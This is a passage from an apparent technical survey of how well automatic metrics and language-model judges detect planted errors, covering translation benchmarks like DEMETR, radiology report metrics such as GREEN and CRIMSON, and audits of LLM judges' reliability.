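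Word-overlap F1, a much cruder metric, would do just as well on the Korean example. Each of the four steps changes exactly two of the 49 words, so F1 against A0 is 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84. Its Pearson and Kendall coefficients are both −1, better than Ragas' averages, although it doesn't measure meaning. The study included no word-overlap baseline. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that it also had no control in which the wording changes step by step while the facts stay the same, and they call adding one a natural next step. Without that control, a falling score could reflect false facts, changed wording, or both.

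Mixing important and minor facts in every group makes the steps more even, but the ladder then can't be used to test whether a metric gives important facts more weight. In the four printed examples, the fact that answers the question becomes wrong at different levels or not at all. The answer about the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" names the wrong songwriter as early as A1, the Korean date is wrong from A3 onward, and the answer about whom the United States won its independence from changes "British" to "Spanish" only at A4. The answer about who breaks ties in the US Senate still names the vice president at A4, so a reader who only wanted to know that could use all five versions. Gharsallah and colleagues note this last problem but give no figure for how often it occurs.

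Claim counting works badly when one fact matters far more than the rest. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o write paragraph-long answers to 6,733 questions and then delete or falsify the most important piece of information in each. They scored the results with FActScore, the share of a text's claims that trusted sources support. On questions with a single correct answer, the average was 82.6% for the original answers, 82.8% for those without the key fact and 76.6% for those with a false one. The answers contained about 22 claims each, so one false claim should lower the score by around 4.5 points, which is close to the 6-point drop they found. Deleting the key fact did not lower the score because FActScore checks only what the answer contains. Ragas' F1 also measures how much of the reference the answer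 covers, so it would fall if the key fact were missing, but no more than if a trivial detail were missing.

Giving key facts more weight can cause false alarms. Wanner and colleagues tried flagging every answer in which any vital claim was false. On the same kind of question, this caught 90% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of those originals may have contained real errors, since a language model wrote them.

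The LLM judges were also limited by their scale, which had only five whole-number grades for the five versions. The grading instructions reserved a 4 for factually correct answers with very minor omissions or imprecisions, so an answer with a false date should get 3 or less, which leaves three grades for A1 to A4. A judge that graded the versions 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2 would never put a worse answer above a better one, but the ties would limit its tie-corrected Kendall coefficient to −0.84. Llama's −0.86 is close to that. The scale can't explain the result for Prometheus 2, which often marked down correct answers.

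The results support only the conclusion that claim-splitting metrics tracked the number of false facts in short encyclopedic answers better than these open models did as judges. Testing whether the metrics also penalize the most serious errors most heavily would require a ladder that varies the severity of errors instead of their number.

### Errors of a worse kind

In *DEMETR* (2022), Karpinska and colleagues planted translation errors of graded severity. They translated 100 sentences from each of ten languages into English with Google Translate and corrected any critical errors. They then made one change at a time, using 35 types of change, which gave about 31,000 examples. The reference was a separate human translation.

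The researchers gave each error type a severity label. A minor error, such as a repeated word or a missing full stop, leaves the meaning easy to recover. A major error removes some detail, as when "religious ceremonies" becomes "religious activities". A critical error removes or falsifies crucial information, such as by negating the sentence or changing a number. Four other types serve as baselines: a nearly empty text, an unrelated translation, shuffled words and the reference itself.

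They first measured paired accuracy for 14 metrics. Selected results, in percent:

| Metric | Minor | Major | Critical | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 47.1 | 81.0 | 76.9 | 66.6 |
| BLEU | 72.5 | 83.4 | 80.3 | 78.7 |
| COMET | 93.5 | 93.0 | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| BERTScore | 98.5 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| PRISM | 99.4 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 98.9 |

The best metric was PRISM, which uses a translation model to score how well the output paraphrases the reference. The worst was ROUGE-2, which counts matching two-word sequences. By this measure, detection looks nearly solved for several learned metrics. One exception was COMET-QE, a version of COMET that uses the source sentence instead of a reference. It averaged 85.2% and did no better than chance when the "translation" belonged to a different sentence.

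Karpinska and colleagues then asked how large the penalties were. Because each metric has its own scale, they divided the drop that an error causes by the drop that an empty text causes:

$$z = \frac{m(t) - m(t')}{m(t) - m(\text{empty})}$$

Here $t$ is the clean translation, $t'$ the damaged one and $m$ the metric's score against the reference. If the clean translation scores 0.90, the empty text 0.10 and a translation with a wrong number 0.86, then $z$ is 0.04/0.80, or 0.05. The averages for the learned metrics were in the wrong order:

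| Planted error | Severity label | Range of z across learned metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Critical | 0.0038 to 0.07 |
| Added word that changes the meaning | Critical | 0.032 to 0.12 |
| Last word repeated four times | Minor | 0.086 to 0.72 |

The ranges for wrong numbers and repeated words do not overlap, so every learned metric penalized repetition more. A reader would find the repetition annoying but still understand the sentence, whereas a reader who sees only the English could not detect a wrong date. BERTScore's ratio was 0.33 for lowercasing the whole sentence and 0.044 for a wrong number. It would therefore usually score a lowercase translation with the right number below a correctly capitalized one with the wrong number. Its 98% accuracy does not reflect this problem, because paired accuracy never compares two different errors.

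COMET-QE had the same problem even though it was trained on MQM ratings, in which annotators mark errors and their severity. Its ratio was 0.46 to 0.72 for repeated words but only 0.16 for a negated sentence or a replaced name.

The ratio is a rough measure. Most metrics don't accept an empty text, so the researchers used a single full stop instead, and a metric that scores a full stop oddly will have distorted ratios. Some baseline ratios went as high as 2.20, which means that the metric scored those texts well below the full stop. Three extra words also change more of the sentence than one altered number does. That may explain the reversed order, but the order is still wrong, as it was in the recipe example.

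*DEMETR* tested metrics from 2022 or earlier, using only translations into English of news and informational sentences of 15 to 25 words. Developers have since also used planted errors to train metrics. *MetricX-24* (2024) reports that *DEMETR* missed several of the metric's known failures, so Google's developers wrote synthetic training examples for those failures and built new test examples to match. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that every metric it tested preferred a real translation to an unrelated or shuffled one, but none was reliable on all types of subtler error. Weak points included wrong tenses, substituted titles, and the modern sense of a word in place of its ancient one.

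### Who decides which error is worse

The *DEMETR* results depend on severity labels that the researchers assigned to whole error types, so every wrong number counts as critical. In one example, the founding date of a Chinese consulate in Houston changes from 1979 to 1997. A historian would call that serious, but a reader who only wants to know whether Houston had a consulate would hardly mind. Still, almost nobody would rank a missing full stop as worse than a negated sentence, and a metric that does so has clearly failed. Whether a missing conjunction is worse than a vague noun is far more open to dispute.

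In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) also set the severities themselves, for errors planted in translations of COVID-19 information into five languages. They counted misspellings, synonyms and reordered words among the minor errors, and omissions and changes of meaning among the critical ones. Their metric translates the output back into English, answers the same questions from the source and from the back-translation, and compares the answers. Its average score correctly fell from 0.815 for spelling errors to 0.496 for altered meaning. But they chose this version from 15 configurations partly because it separated minor from critical errors well on the same data, so some of the gap may be due to selection. Robustness tests, unlike *AskQE*, usually don't count synonyms as errors.

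In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn these decisions into explicit rules for scoring document parsers, which convert pages into text and tables. A critical error, such as a wrong value in a form, must lower the score by at least 10 points out of 100, a major error by at least 5, and a minor error by between 1 and 25. Harmless changes must not lower it at all. They call such a policy "expert judgment, not a measurement". The rules ensure that a wrong amount lowers the score even on a long page, but they do not fully enforce the order of severity. A metric that took 20 points off for a typo and 10 for a wrong amount would still comply.

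Doulcet and colleagues then had coding agents revise their metrics until the score drops came closer to the rules, with people reviewing the changes. Their formatting metric met the target for 96% of critical errors, compared with 5% for the previous version. They developed and tested the metrics on the same scenarios, so the 96% measures how well the metric fits the rules on cases used in development. They also work for a company whose parser came first in the benchmark, so they have an interest in which errors count most.

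An LLM judge tested as an alternative, Claude Haiku 5.5 (a 2026 model) with a published prompt, usually preferred a correct output to a faulty one. When both outputs contained errors, it chose the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons, though the test used only one page per error type and one judgment per comparison. Like the learned metrics in *DEMETR*, the judge was much more reliable at detecting an error than at ranking two by severity.

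Leaving the decision to experts would not settle every case, since trained annotators in *Beyond Prompts* also underrated the severity of major translation errors. Doulcet and colleagues' benchmark instead records the errors it detects separately from the penalties, so a bank and a library can each set their own penalties and recompute the scores without rerunning the parsers.

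## Expert-labelled radiology reports: all three tests in one field

In the tests on translations and parsed documents, researchers mostly decided for themselves which errors were serious. Radiology offers a firmer basis for that judgment, because a clinician can work out how a wrong word would affect a doctor's decisions. In an example from Li and colleagues, a rewritten report extends a tumor from the tip of the right lung to both lungs. This would move the patient to a more advanced cancer stage, and doctors might rule out surgery that could have cured the disease. Writing "lesion" for "mass" would not change the stage or the treatment. Several teams have therefore tested metrics on radiology reports, mostly for chest X-rays, with clinicians checking or supplying the labels.

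### What the medical metrics count

General metrics such as BLEU and BERTScore don't compare diagnoses, so radiology researchers built their own metrics. CheXbert labels a report for 14 chest conditions as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned, and its F1 score measures how well the generated report's labels match the reference's. It gives small and large pleural effusions (fluid around the lung) the same label. RadGraph turns each report into a graph, with clinical entities as nodes and the relations between them as edges. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, a review, explains that RadGraph F1 averages the F1 scores for matching nodes and matching edges.

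GREEN uses a language model to count errors. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and then trained a small open model on its answers. The model lists the findings that two reports share and the errors that could change treatment, and the score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

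CRIMSON also weighs each finding. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, worked out the weights with chest radiologists: 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for one that changes treatment but can wait, 0.25 for one that merely deserves a mention, and 0 for an expected change such as a worn spine in an old patient. The patient's age and the reason for the scan can change the weight. The basic formula is

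$$S = \frac{C - E}{W}$$

where $C$ is the credit for findings that the report gets right, $E$ the total weight of its false findings and $W$ the total weight of the reference's findings. A correct finding earns its full weight, or part of it if a detail such as the side of the body is wrong. A report that calls a sick patient normal scores 0, and one with more false weight than credit scores below 0.

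Suppose the reference describes a collapsed lung that needs immediate treatment and a nodule. One generated report mentions only the collapsed lung, and another only the nodule. GREEN gives both reports 1/2 if it counts each omission as significant. CRIMSON weights the collapsed lung 1 and the nodule 0.5, so it gives the first report 1/1.5, or 0.67, and the second 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

### Six radiologists and 200 reports

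Developers usually validate these metrics on ReXVal, a 2023 data set that pairs each of 50 chest X-ray reports from a US hospital with four candidates. The candidates are reports on other patients, each chosen as the best match according to a different metric. Six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate in six categories: false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severity, invented comparisons with an earlier scan, and missing comparisons. They also marked whether each error was clinically significant. According to *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a review, the original study found that BLEU and label-based F1 did not match the radiologists' assessments, while BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were more reliable.

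Li and colleagues consider this a weak standard because the radiologists often disagreed. For each heading, they averaged the Pearson correlations between every pair of radiologists' counts. For significant errors, the averages ranged from 0.12 (invented comparisons) to 0.55 (false findings), depending on the heading and on how the candidates were chosen. For insignificant errors, they ranged from slightly below zero to 0.32, so for some headings one radiologist's count did not predict another's.

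The objection is weaker when researchers combine the counts. Most comparisons use the average of the six radiologists, and averaging cancels some of the noise. If the raters are interchangeable and any two of them correlate at $r$, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With six raters, a correlation of 0.55 between individual raters gives their combined ratings a reliability of 0.88, and a correlation of 0.12 gives 0.45. Under the ceiling that Xiao and colleagues describe, a perfectly reliable metric could reach a correlation of at most 0.94 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Adding the counts across headings also improves reliability, because a single heading often has a count of zero or one. Ostmeier and colleagues found Kendall correlations of 0.48 to 0.64 between radiologists on the total number of errors. Pairs of radiologists differed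 by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report.

Li and colleagues raise two other objections that do not depend on agreement. The six headings do not cover wrong measurements, contradictions within a report or lost expressions of doubt. ReXVal records counts but not reasons, so nobody can check why a radiologist considered an error significant.

### Four hundred rewritten reports

For *ReEvalMed*, Li and colleagues worked with clinicians to list 12 aspects of a report that a metric should handle. They are location, severity, the description of a finding, negation, the type of scan, size and distance, comparison with earlier scans, internal contradiction, uncertainty, terminology, typing and grammar errors, and style. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote real reports, changing one aspect at a time in a way that either would or would not matter to a patient. Clinicians reviewed every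 pair of original and rewritten reports, and each pair has a written explanation.

| Aspect | Significant error | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Size and distance | A 3 cm mass becomes 8 cm | A breathing tube is 0.9 cm from a landmark, not within 1 cm |
| Comparison | Fluid in the lungs has worsened, not improved | "No interval change" becomes "essentially unchanged" |
| Location | Rib fractures move from left to right | "Retrocardiac" becomes "behind the heart" |
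| Uncertainty | "Indeterminate" pneumonia becomes definite | A "possible" infiltrate becomes "likely" |

The test set has 200 significant pairs and 200 harmless ones. Four aspects (location, severity, description and comparison) each contribute 30 pairs to each half, ten each for omissions, inventions and inaccuracies, and the other eight aspects each contribute ten. Some harmless pairs are not paraphrases but add or drop a real detail that clinicians consider unimportant, such as food in the esophagus, so the robustness half also tests whether a metric can distinguish important facts from unimportant ones. A few labels are debatable, since a doctor might well treat a "likely" infiltrate differently from a "possible" one.

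The two headline scores are the plain averages described earlier, which should be low for the significant pairs and high for the harmless ones. These are some of the averages on a 100-point scale:

| Metric | Significant errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| AlignScore | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
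| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Seven of the nine metrics in the study scored the significant errors higher than the harmless changes. Only CheXbert and GREEN scored the harmless changes higher, by 2.7 and 0.5 points, and GREEN's gap is far smaller than the uncertainty of about four points in each of its averages.

GREEN's near-tie combines large gaps in opposite directions. When the rewrite concerned the type of scan, GREEN averaged 69 on significant errors and 91 on harmless changes, which is the correct order. When the rewrite added an invented detail about severity, GREEN averaged 83 on significant errors and 57 on harmless changes. Each average covers only ten pairs, but the second result suggests that GREEN penalizes unimportant additions heavily.

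### Long texts in one half and short texts in the other

The two halves differ in how much context they include as well as in clinical importance. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report in the significant pairs, so that the planted error would be the main difference. In the harmless pairs they cut the context, sometimes down to the changed phrase, so that metrics could not score well just because two long reports look alike.

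Trimming the text around a change has a large effect on any metric that measures overlap. If "3-cm" becomes "8-cm" in a 40-word report, the word-overlap F1 is 39/40, or 0.98. The harmless change from "A 3-cm mass" to "A 3-cm lesion" also replaces one word, but without the rest of the report it scores 2/3, or 0.67. With the other 37 words restored, it would score 0.98 too. BLEU averaged exactly 0 on the ten harmless inaccuracies about severity, probably because the trimmed texts were too short to share a run of four words. It averaged 90 on the corresponding significant errors.

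A wrongly counted error lowers the GREEN score more in a short text, because the formula divides the number of matched findings by the number of matched findings plus errors. One such error lowers the score to 0.5 when there is one matched finding, but only to 0.83 when there are five.

The June 2026 follow-up by Lu and colleagues shows the problem more clearly, although it had a different purpose. At the maximin cut-off explained earlier, BLEU rejected only 38 of the 200 significant errors and accepted only 38 of the 200 harmless changes, or 19% of each.

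Reversing the verdicts would therefore get 162 of 200 right on each side, or 81%, a better average than any of the study's 11 scoring metrics achieved, including those that use a large language model. Under the reversed rule, a report is dangerous if it closely resembles the reference and harmless if it doesn't, which makes no medical sense. The rule works only because the long, nearly identical texts are in one half of the test set and the short ones are in the other. An accuracy far below 50% on this test set therefore mostly measures how strongly a metric depends on overlap. It doesn't show how the metric would handle a significant and a harmless edit to the same full-length report.

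The results of other metrics fit this explanation. BERTScore rejected 24% of the significant errors and accepted 24% of the harmless changes, and RadGraph scored 28.5% on both. AlignScore and CheXbert were close to 50%, about what guessing would give. GREEN was also no better than guessing, rejecting 53.5% of the significant errors and accepting 41.5% of the harmless changes. CRIMSON did much better, rejecting 75.0% of the errors and accepting 80.5% of the harmless changes.

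CRIMSON and GREEN correlate almost equally well with the number of significant errors in ReXVal. Across its four sets of candidate reports, Baharoon and colleagues report Kendall correlations of 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON and 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN. They also wrote RadJudge, a set of 30 test cases in which three radiologists had to agree on how to rank the candidate reports. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, GREEN 10, CheXbert 8, RadGraph 5 and BLEU 4. Part of CRIMSON's lead comes from the test's design, since the same team built the metric and the test around the same principles. Three cases depend on the patient's age or the reason for the scan, which the other metrics don't take into account. The result from Lu and colleagues is more persuasive because a different team ran the test.

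### Five groups of four reports

To test monotonicity, Li and colleagues took four reference reports from ReXVal and rewrote each at five levels of severity:

| Group | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Style only | "Should be repositioned" becomes "consideration should be given to repositioning" |
| 1 | Minor factual error | "Mild cardiomegaly" becomes "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette" |
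| 2 | One significant error | The finding moves to different lobes of the lungs |
| 3 | Several significant errors, usually three | A report of no disease gains three false findings |
| 4 | Contradiction | The report states that a catheter is gone, then describes it as out of place |

Every metric's average fell from group 0 to group 1 and from group 2 to group 3, but rose from group 1 to group 2, where the errors start to matter clinically, and from group 3 to group 4.

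The first rise probably has the same cause as BLEU's reversed accuracy. Li and colleagues explain that the harmless errors in group 1 often changed more of the text than the single serious error in group 2 did. The test shows that metrics follow the amount of changed text, but it can't show whether they also respond to severity, because severity and the amount of changed text moved in opposite directions. Separating the two effects would require versions with the same number of changed words at every level.

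The second rise depends on the ranking. Li and colleagues put contradictions last because they destroy a clinician's trust in the report. One could argue the reverse, since a doctor who notices a contradiction will look at the scan again, whereas three consistent false findings give the doctor no reason to. Both cases are also more doubtful because the samples are small. One unusual rewrite can change an average of four pairs a lot, and Li and colleagues report no error bars for the groups. Groups 0 and 1 are also hard to tell apart, as the example for group 1 is almost a synonym.

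### Judges that see danger everywhere

Lu and colleagues also tested eight language models from 2025 as judges. Each model read the reference and the rewritten report, listed the differences and labeled each one critical, significant or insignificant. One critical or significant label was enough to reject the report. In the "one pass" columns, the model did all of this in one answer. In the "two passes" columns, it first listed the differences and then judged the severity of each in a separate call. The first figure is the share of significant errors the model rejected, and the second is the share of harmless changes it accepted.

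| Judge | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5 / 42.5 | 95.0 / 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 / 84.0 | 98.0 / 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0 / 57.5 | 65.0 / 79.5 |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5 / 64.0 | 97.5 / 5.5 |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 100.0 / 23.0 | 96.0 / 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5 / 8.0 | 95.5 / 9.0 |

In one pass, GPT-5.1 missed almost no significant errors but rejected more than half of the harmless changes. Hulu-Med caught every significant error but rejected 77% of the harmless changes. Lu and colleagues call this pattern discrimination bias. Of the eight judges, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well in one pass at both catching significant errors and accepting harmless changes. Unlike BLEU's reversed result, the pattern can't come from overlap alone, because the judges rejected most of the long reports with significant errors and many of the short reports with harmless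 changes.

The size of the bias is less certain. The published scoring rule covers only reports in which a judge finds at least one difference, but finding none is a sensible answer to a pure rewording. If the scoring counted such answers as wrong, it understated robustness. The results also depend on the test set. Qwen3-8B accepted 76% of the harmless changes on 50 short reports from another collection, Open-i, against 8% on *ReEvalMed*. Lu and colleagues attribute the better results to Open-i's simple reports and short sentences.

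Splitting the task, so that a model first finds the differences and then assesses each one, should have helped but had mixed results. GPT-5.1's average over the two sides rose from 70.5% to 82.3%, but Claude's fell from 87.8% to 74.5%, and LingShu rejected nearly every harmless report.

The rejection rule explains much of this. Suppose a judge wrongly calls a harmless difference significant 20% of the time. If it lists one difference, it rejects 20% of harmless reports. If it lists four and judges each independently, it rejects

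$$1 - 0.8^4 = 59\%$$

A longer list also makes the judge more likely to catch a real error, so discrimination rises as robustness falls. The second pass can have the opposite effect by dismissing differences that the first pass should not have listed. This keeps harmless reports from being penalised, but the second pass can also wrongly dismiss a significant error, and it can't recover one that the first pass missed. The net effect depends on how many differences a model lists and how strictly it judges each one. Formatting failures also affected the results, because the researchers couldn't assign many of Gemini's and LingShu's two-pass answers to any aspect.

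### What 4,000 synthetic pairs taught small models

Lu and colleagues then tried to teach small models to distinguish significant errors from harmless changes. They took 2,000 real reports and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make two versions of each, one with a significant error and one with a harmless change. A clinician checked 400 of the resulting 4,000 pairs and flagged 28. Some of these had the wrong severity label, and in one pair the two reports were identical.

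The models were trained in two stages. They first learned to produce the right output from examples. Then, through direct preference optimization, they learned to prefer an answer with the correct severity label over an answer to the same question with the label flipped. With one pass, MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, started at 49.0% on significant errors and 9.0% on harmless changes. It reached 60.5% and 93.0% after the first stage, and 75.5% and 80.0% after the second. Qwen3-8B with two passes went from 95.5% and 9.0% to 78.5% and 70.5%.

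These gains probably don't come from the trimmed test set. Claude was told to leave the rest of each report unchanged and keep its length within 20% of the original, so the training pairs did not teach the models that short texts are harmless. A more serious concern is that Claude wrote the guidelines for each kind of error after analyzing the *ReEvalMed* test examples. It was told not to reuse or paraphrase them, but the models still learned from the definitions that the test uses.

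The trained MedGemma and CRIMSON both average 77.8%. The tested version of CRIMSON is also a MedGemma model, but it was trained on 140,000 pairs. Lu and colleagues write that their models surpass medical models with 32 billion parameters. This is true of the lower of the two accuracies, which is 75.5% for MedGemma and 64.0% for LingShu in one pass, but LingShu has the higher average, at 81.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the training data, stayed ahead on both measures. The Open-i reports can't settle the comparison because several metrics got all 50 right.

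### The same questions on CT reports

CT reports are longer than X-ray reports and contain more measurements and anatomical detail. *CTest-Metric*, from January 2026, ran three tests on eight metrics, using CT reports from seven report generators. In the first test, for robustness, the researchers had a language model reword the generated reports and compared the scores before and after. Scores on BLEU, ROUGE and the other general metrics fell by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and the generator. RadGraph F1 changed by between −42% and +69%. GREEN and CRG, a metric that compares lists of conditions much as CheXbert does, changed least.

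For the error test, the model planted one, two or multiple errors in the reference reports, and each metric scored the faulty versions against the originals. GREEN fell by 0.08, 0.13 and 0.61, and RadGraph F1 by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.40. BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 even with multiple errors. All these averages moved in the right direction, unlike those in the five groups of *ReEvalMed*. But the test started from exact copies and increased the number of errors, so more errors also meant more changed text. The planted errors were mostly swaps of left and right and changes to negations, and nobody independently checked the edits.

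In the third test, clinicians rated 175 generated reports, the 25 from each generator on which the metrics disagreed most. GREEN had the highest Spearman correlation with the ratings, at 0.70, followed by RadGraph F1 at 0.53. The general metrics were between 0.26 and 0.35, and CRG's correlation was negative. CRG's scores changed little under rewording because they depend almost entirely on which conditions a report mentions, but the clinicians' ratings depended on much more than that. Because the test used only reports on which the metrics disagreed, the correlations may be different for ordinary reports.

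A newer CT test varies the number of errors while controlling style and length. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of 100 reports three times in a single style, planting zero to seven errors in each version. Two radiologists, who did not know what Claude had planted, compared each of the 300 versions with its reference and recorded every error they found. They recorded more errors when more had been planted, from 0.1 per reading for versions with none to 4.2 for versions with five to seven.

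Claude was asked for clinically significant errors only, but the radiologists judged just 29% of the errors they recorded to be significant. They considered 71% of the invented findings insignificant, because an extra finding is often benign. They also agreed much more on how many errors a report contained (Kendall correlation 0.69) than on how many were significant (0.40).

This is a problem for *ReEvalMed*, where every accuracy depends on that distinction. Its clinicians reviewed rewrites that a model had made either significant or harmless, but Li and colleagues do not report how often independent readers would give the same labels. Some of the judges' false alarms may be cases on which radiologists would also disagree.

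The table below compares the metrics that appear in several of these tests. The ReXVal column gives Kendall correlations with the total number of errors, and the *ReEvalMed* column gives the two accuracies at the maximin cut-off. The third column gives Spearman correlations on the 175 CT reports, and the last gives Kendall correlations with significant errors on the 300 CT versions.

| Metric | ReXVal | *ReEvalMed* | 175 CT reports | 300 CT versions |
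|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 75.0 / 80.5 | not tested | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 53.5 / 41.5 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 28.5 / 28.5 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 24.0 / 24.0 | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 19.0 / 19.0 | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.01 |

The tests rank the metrics in the same order wherever the figures allow a comparison, but they give different results on whether a metric is good enough to use. GREEN looks reliable on the 175 reports and poor on the 300 versions. The 175 reports came from seven generators and probably varied widely in quality, while the 300 versions are close copies of correct reports that differ in a few details. BLEU's correlation was about zero when style and length no longer indicated a report's quality, which supports the view that trimmed context caused its reversed result on *ReEvalMed*.

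CRIMSON's developers designed it for chest X-rays, which may have lowered its score on CT. Corbière and colleagues' metric uses a language model to extract the findings from both reports, match them and grade each difference. It reached 0.45 on the 300 versions, slightly above the 0.40 agreement between two radiologists on which errors in the same report matter, although its developers also built the test. The same model scored 0.42 when asked in a single prompt to count the significant errors. Using newer models as the judge, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made little difference, as seven of the eight models tested scored between 0.40 and 0.48. A better judge may not score much higher while radiologists agree so little with each other.

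## Audits of language models used as judges

With the same settings, BLEU always gives the same score to the same pair of texts. A language model used as a judge is less dependable, because its verdict also depends on its setup. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a combination of six parts: the model, the template that formats the conversation, the grading instructions, the settings for generating text, the parser that extracts the verdict from the model's answer, and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these produces a different judge, which needs its own test.

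A language model asked which of two texts is better may change its verdict if the texts swap places, if the prompt says "superior" instead of "better", or if the same request is sent again. A parser can also fail to read the verdict. Usami and colleagues told Devstral Small 2, an open model, to return its verdict in a strict data format, but it added code fences to 211 of 612 answers, and the parser rejected them. The researchers allowed at most 1% invalid answers, so they reported no quality results for this judge. They also excluded gpt-oss-20b for 33 invalid answers out of 612, although it had picked the better text 98% of the time under a neutral prompt. A more forgiving parser might have made both models usable.

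### Faults that leave the score unchanged

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), an early audit known as FBI, tested whether judges detect faults planted in answers. GPT-4 Turbo answered about 500 questions and then edited its own answers. Graduate students checked every edit that added a fault. Of the 2,400 edited answers, 1,884 contain a fault from one of 22 categories, such as a misspelling, events in the wrong order, a wrong name, an ignored instruction or a wrong formula. The other 516 contain only harmless changes, such as paraphrases.

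The researchers tested five models from 2024 or earlier: GPT-4 Turbo, a Gemini model, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained for judging. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases, though this average covers very different set-ups. The table combines GPT-4 Turbo's results on the four groups of faults, weighted by the number of answers in each. A fault counts as detected if the score changed or, in the last row, if the judge did not give full marks.

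| What GPT-4 Turbo received or had to do | Faults detected | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Give a score only | 42% | 83% |
| Explain, then score | 52% | 71% |
| Explain, then score with a grading rubric | 33% | 96% |
| Explain, then score against a correct answer | 79% | 63% |

With the rubric, the judge misses two thirds of the faults, mostly because the rubric made it less reactive to edits of every kind. The two figures add up to 129% with the rubric and 123% without it, where guessing would give 100%. Part of the reason is that the rubric had only three grades, though widening it to five helped only slightly.

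Giving judges the correct answer (last row) helped most, but that answer was the original, undamaged text, and open-ended questions rarely come with a correct answer. It also made some judges very strict. Llama 3 70B detected 97% of the faults in this set-up but gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites. Prometheus 2 did worse than guessing, because it gave full marks to more of the faulty answers (44%) than of the harmless rewrites (38%).

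Even when GPT-4 Turbo was given the original and the damaged answer side by side, with detailed rules, it failed to choose the original for 64% of the faults in long-form writing and 32% of those in reasoning problems. The researchers also read the explanations that accompanied unchanged scores and found that some mentioned the fault, but counting these as detections improved the results only a little.

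### Tests of changed and unchanged meaning

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the RAND Corporation, describes an open library that generates such audits for a given benchmark and judge. In one test, a language model rewrites a response so that the correct verdict is reversed. Other tests keep the meaning but paraphrase the response, lengthen or shorten it, or change only its layout by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. The library also submits exact copies to check for random variation, writes new responses for each grade of a scale, and edits the transcripts of AI agents so that they break or satisfy the grading rules.

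The judges tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Three of the four benchmarks concern safety: HarmBench (requests for harmful content), FORTRESS (misuse that threatens national security) and AgentHarm (harmful tasks for AI agents). The fourth, PERSUADE, consists of school essays graded from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the expected ones, averaged over the four judges.

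| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed verdict | not run | 63% | 50% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Layout changes (three tests) | 35% to 53% | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Exact copy | 38% | 68% | 83% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally did more damage than wording changes, except on FORTRESS. The results for exact copies weaken that conclusion for the essays. Judges gave the expected grade to only 38% of the unchanged essays, and adding blank lines, the layout change with the worst result, lowered this only to 35%. The essay test also required an exact match, so a grade of 4 instead of 5 counted as a complete failure. On essays written for each grade, GPT-4o was off by an average of only 0.23 grades. The evidence for a layout effect is better on HarmBench, where all three layout tests scored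 below the exact copies.

Each of these figures is based on very few items, because the researchers selected ten from each of the three benchmarks in the table. If a judge gets 6 of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 26% to 88%.

On the agent transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to miss violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to reject transcripts that followed the rules. Opus, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 here because Sonnet's reasoning often contradicted its own score, caught 11 of 16 transcripts that broke the rules and accepted 15 of 16 that satisfied them. Gemini caught 14 but accepted only 12. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest judge, had the highest average on HarmBench (74%) and FORTRESS (79%) but reached only 53% on the essays. The results show that none of the four judges is reliable on every task, but the samples are too small to rank them.

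### Identical answers and answers of equal quality

Usami and colleagues test a judge by giving it two identical answers, which they call a null test. The only correct verdict is a tie, so the test needs no human labels. If the judge picks a winner, they call this dark current, after the engineering term for the small current a light sensor produces even in complete darkness.

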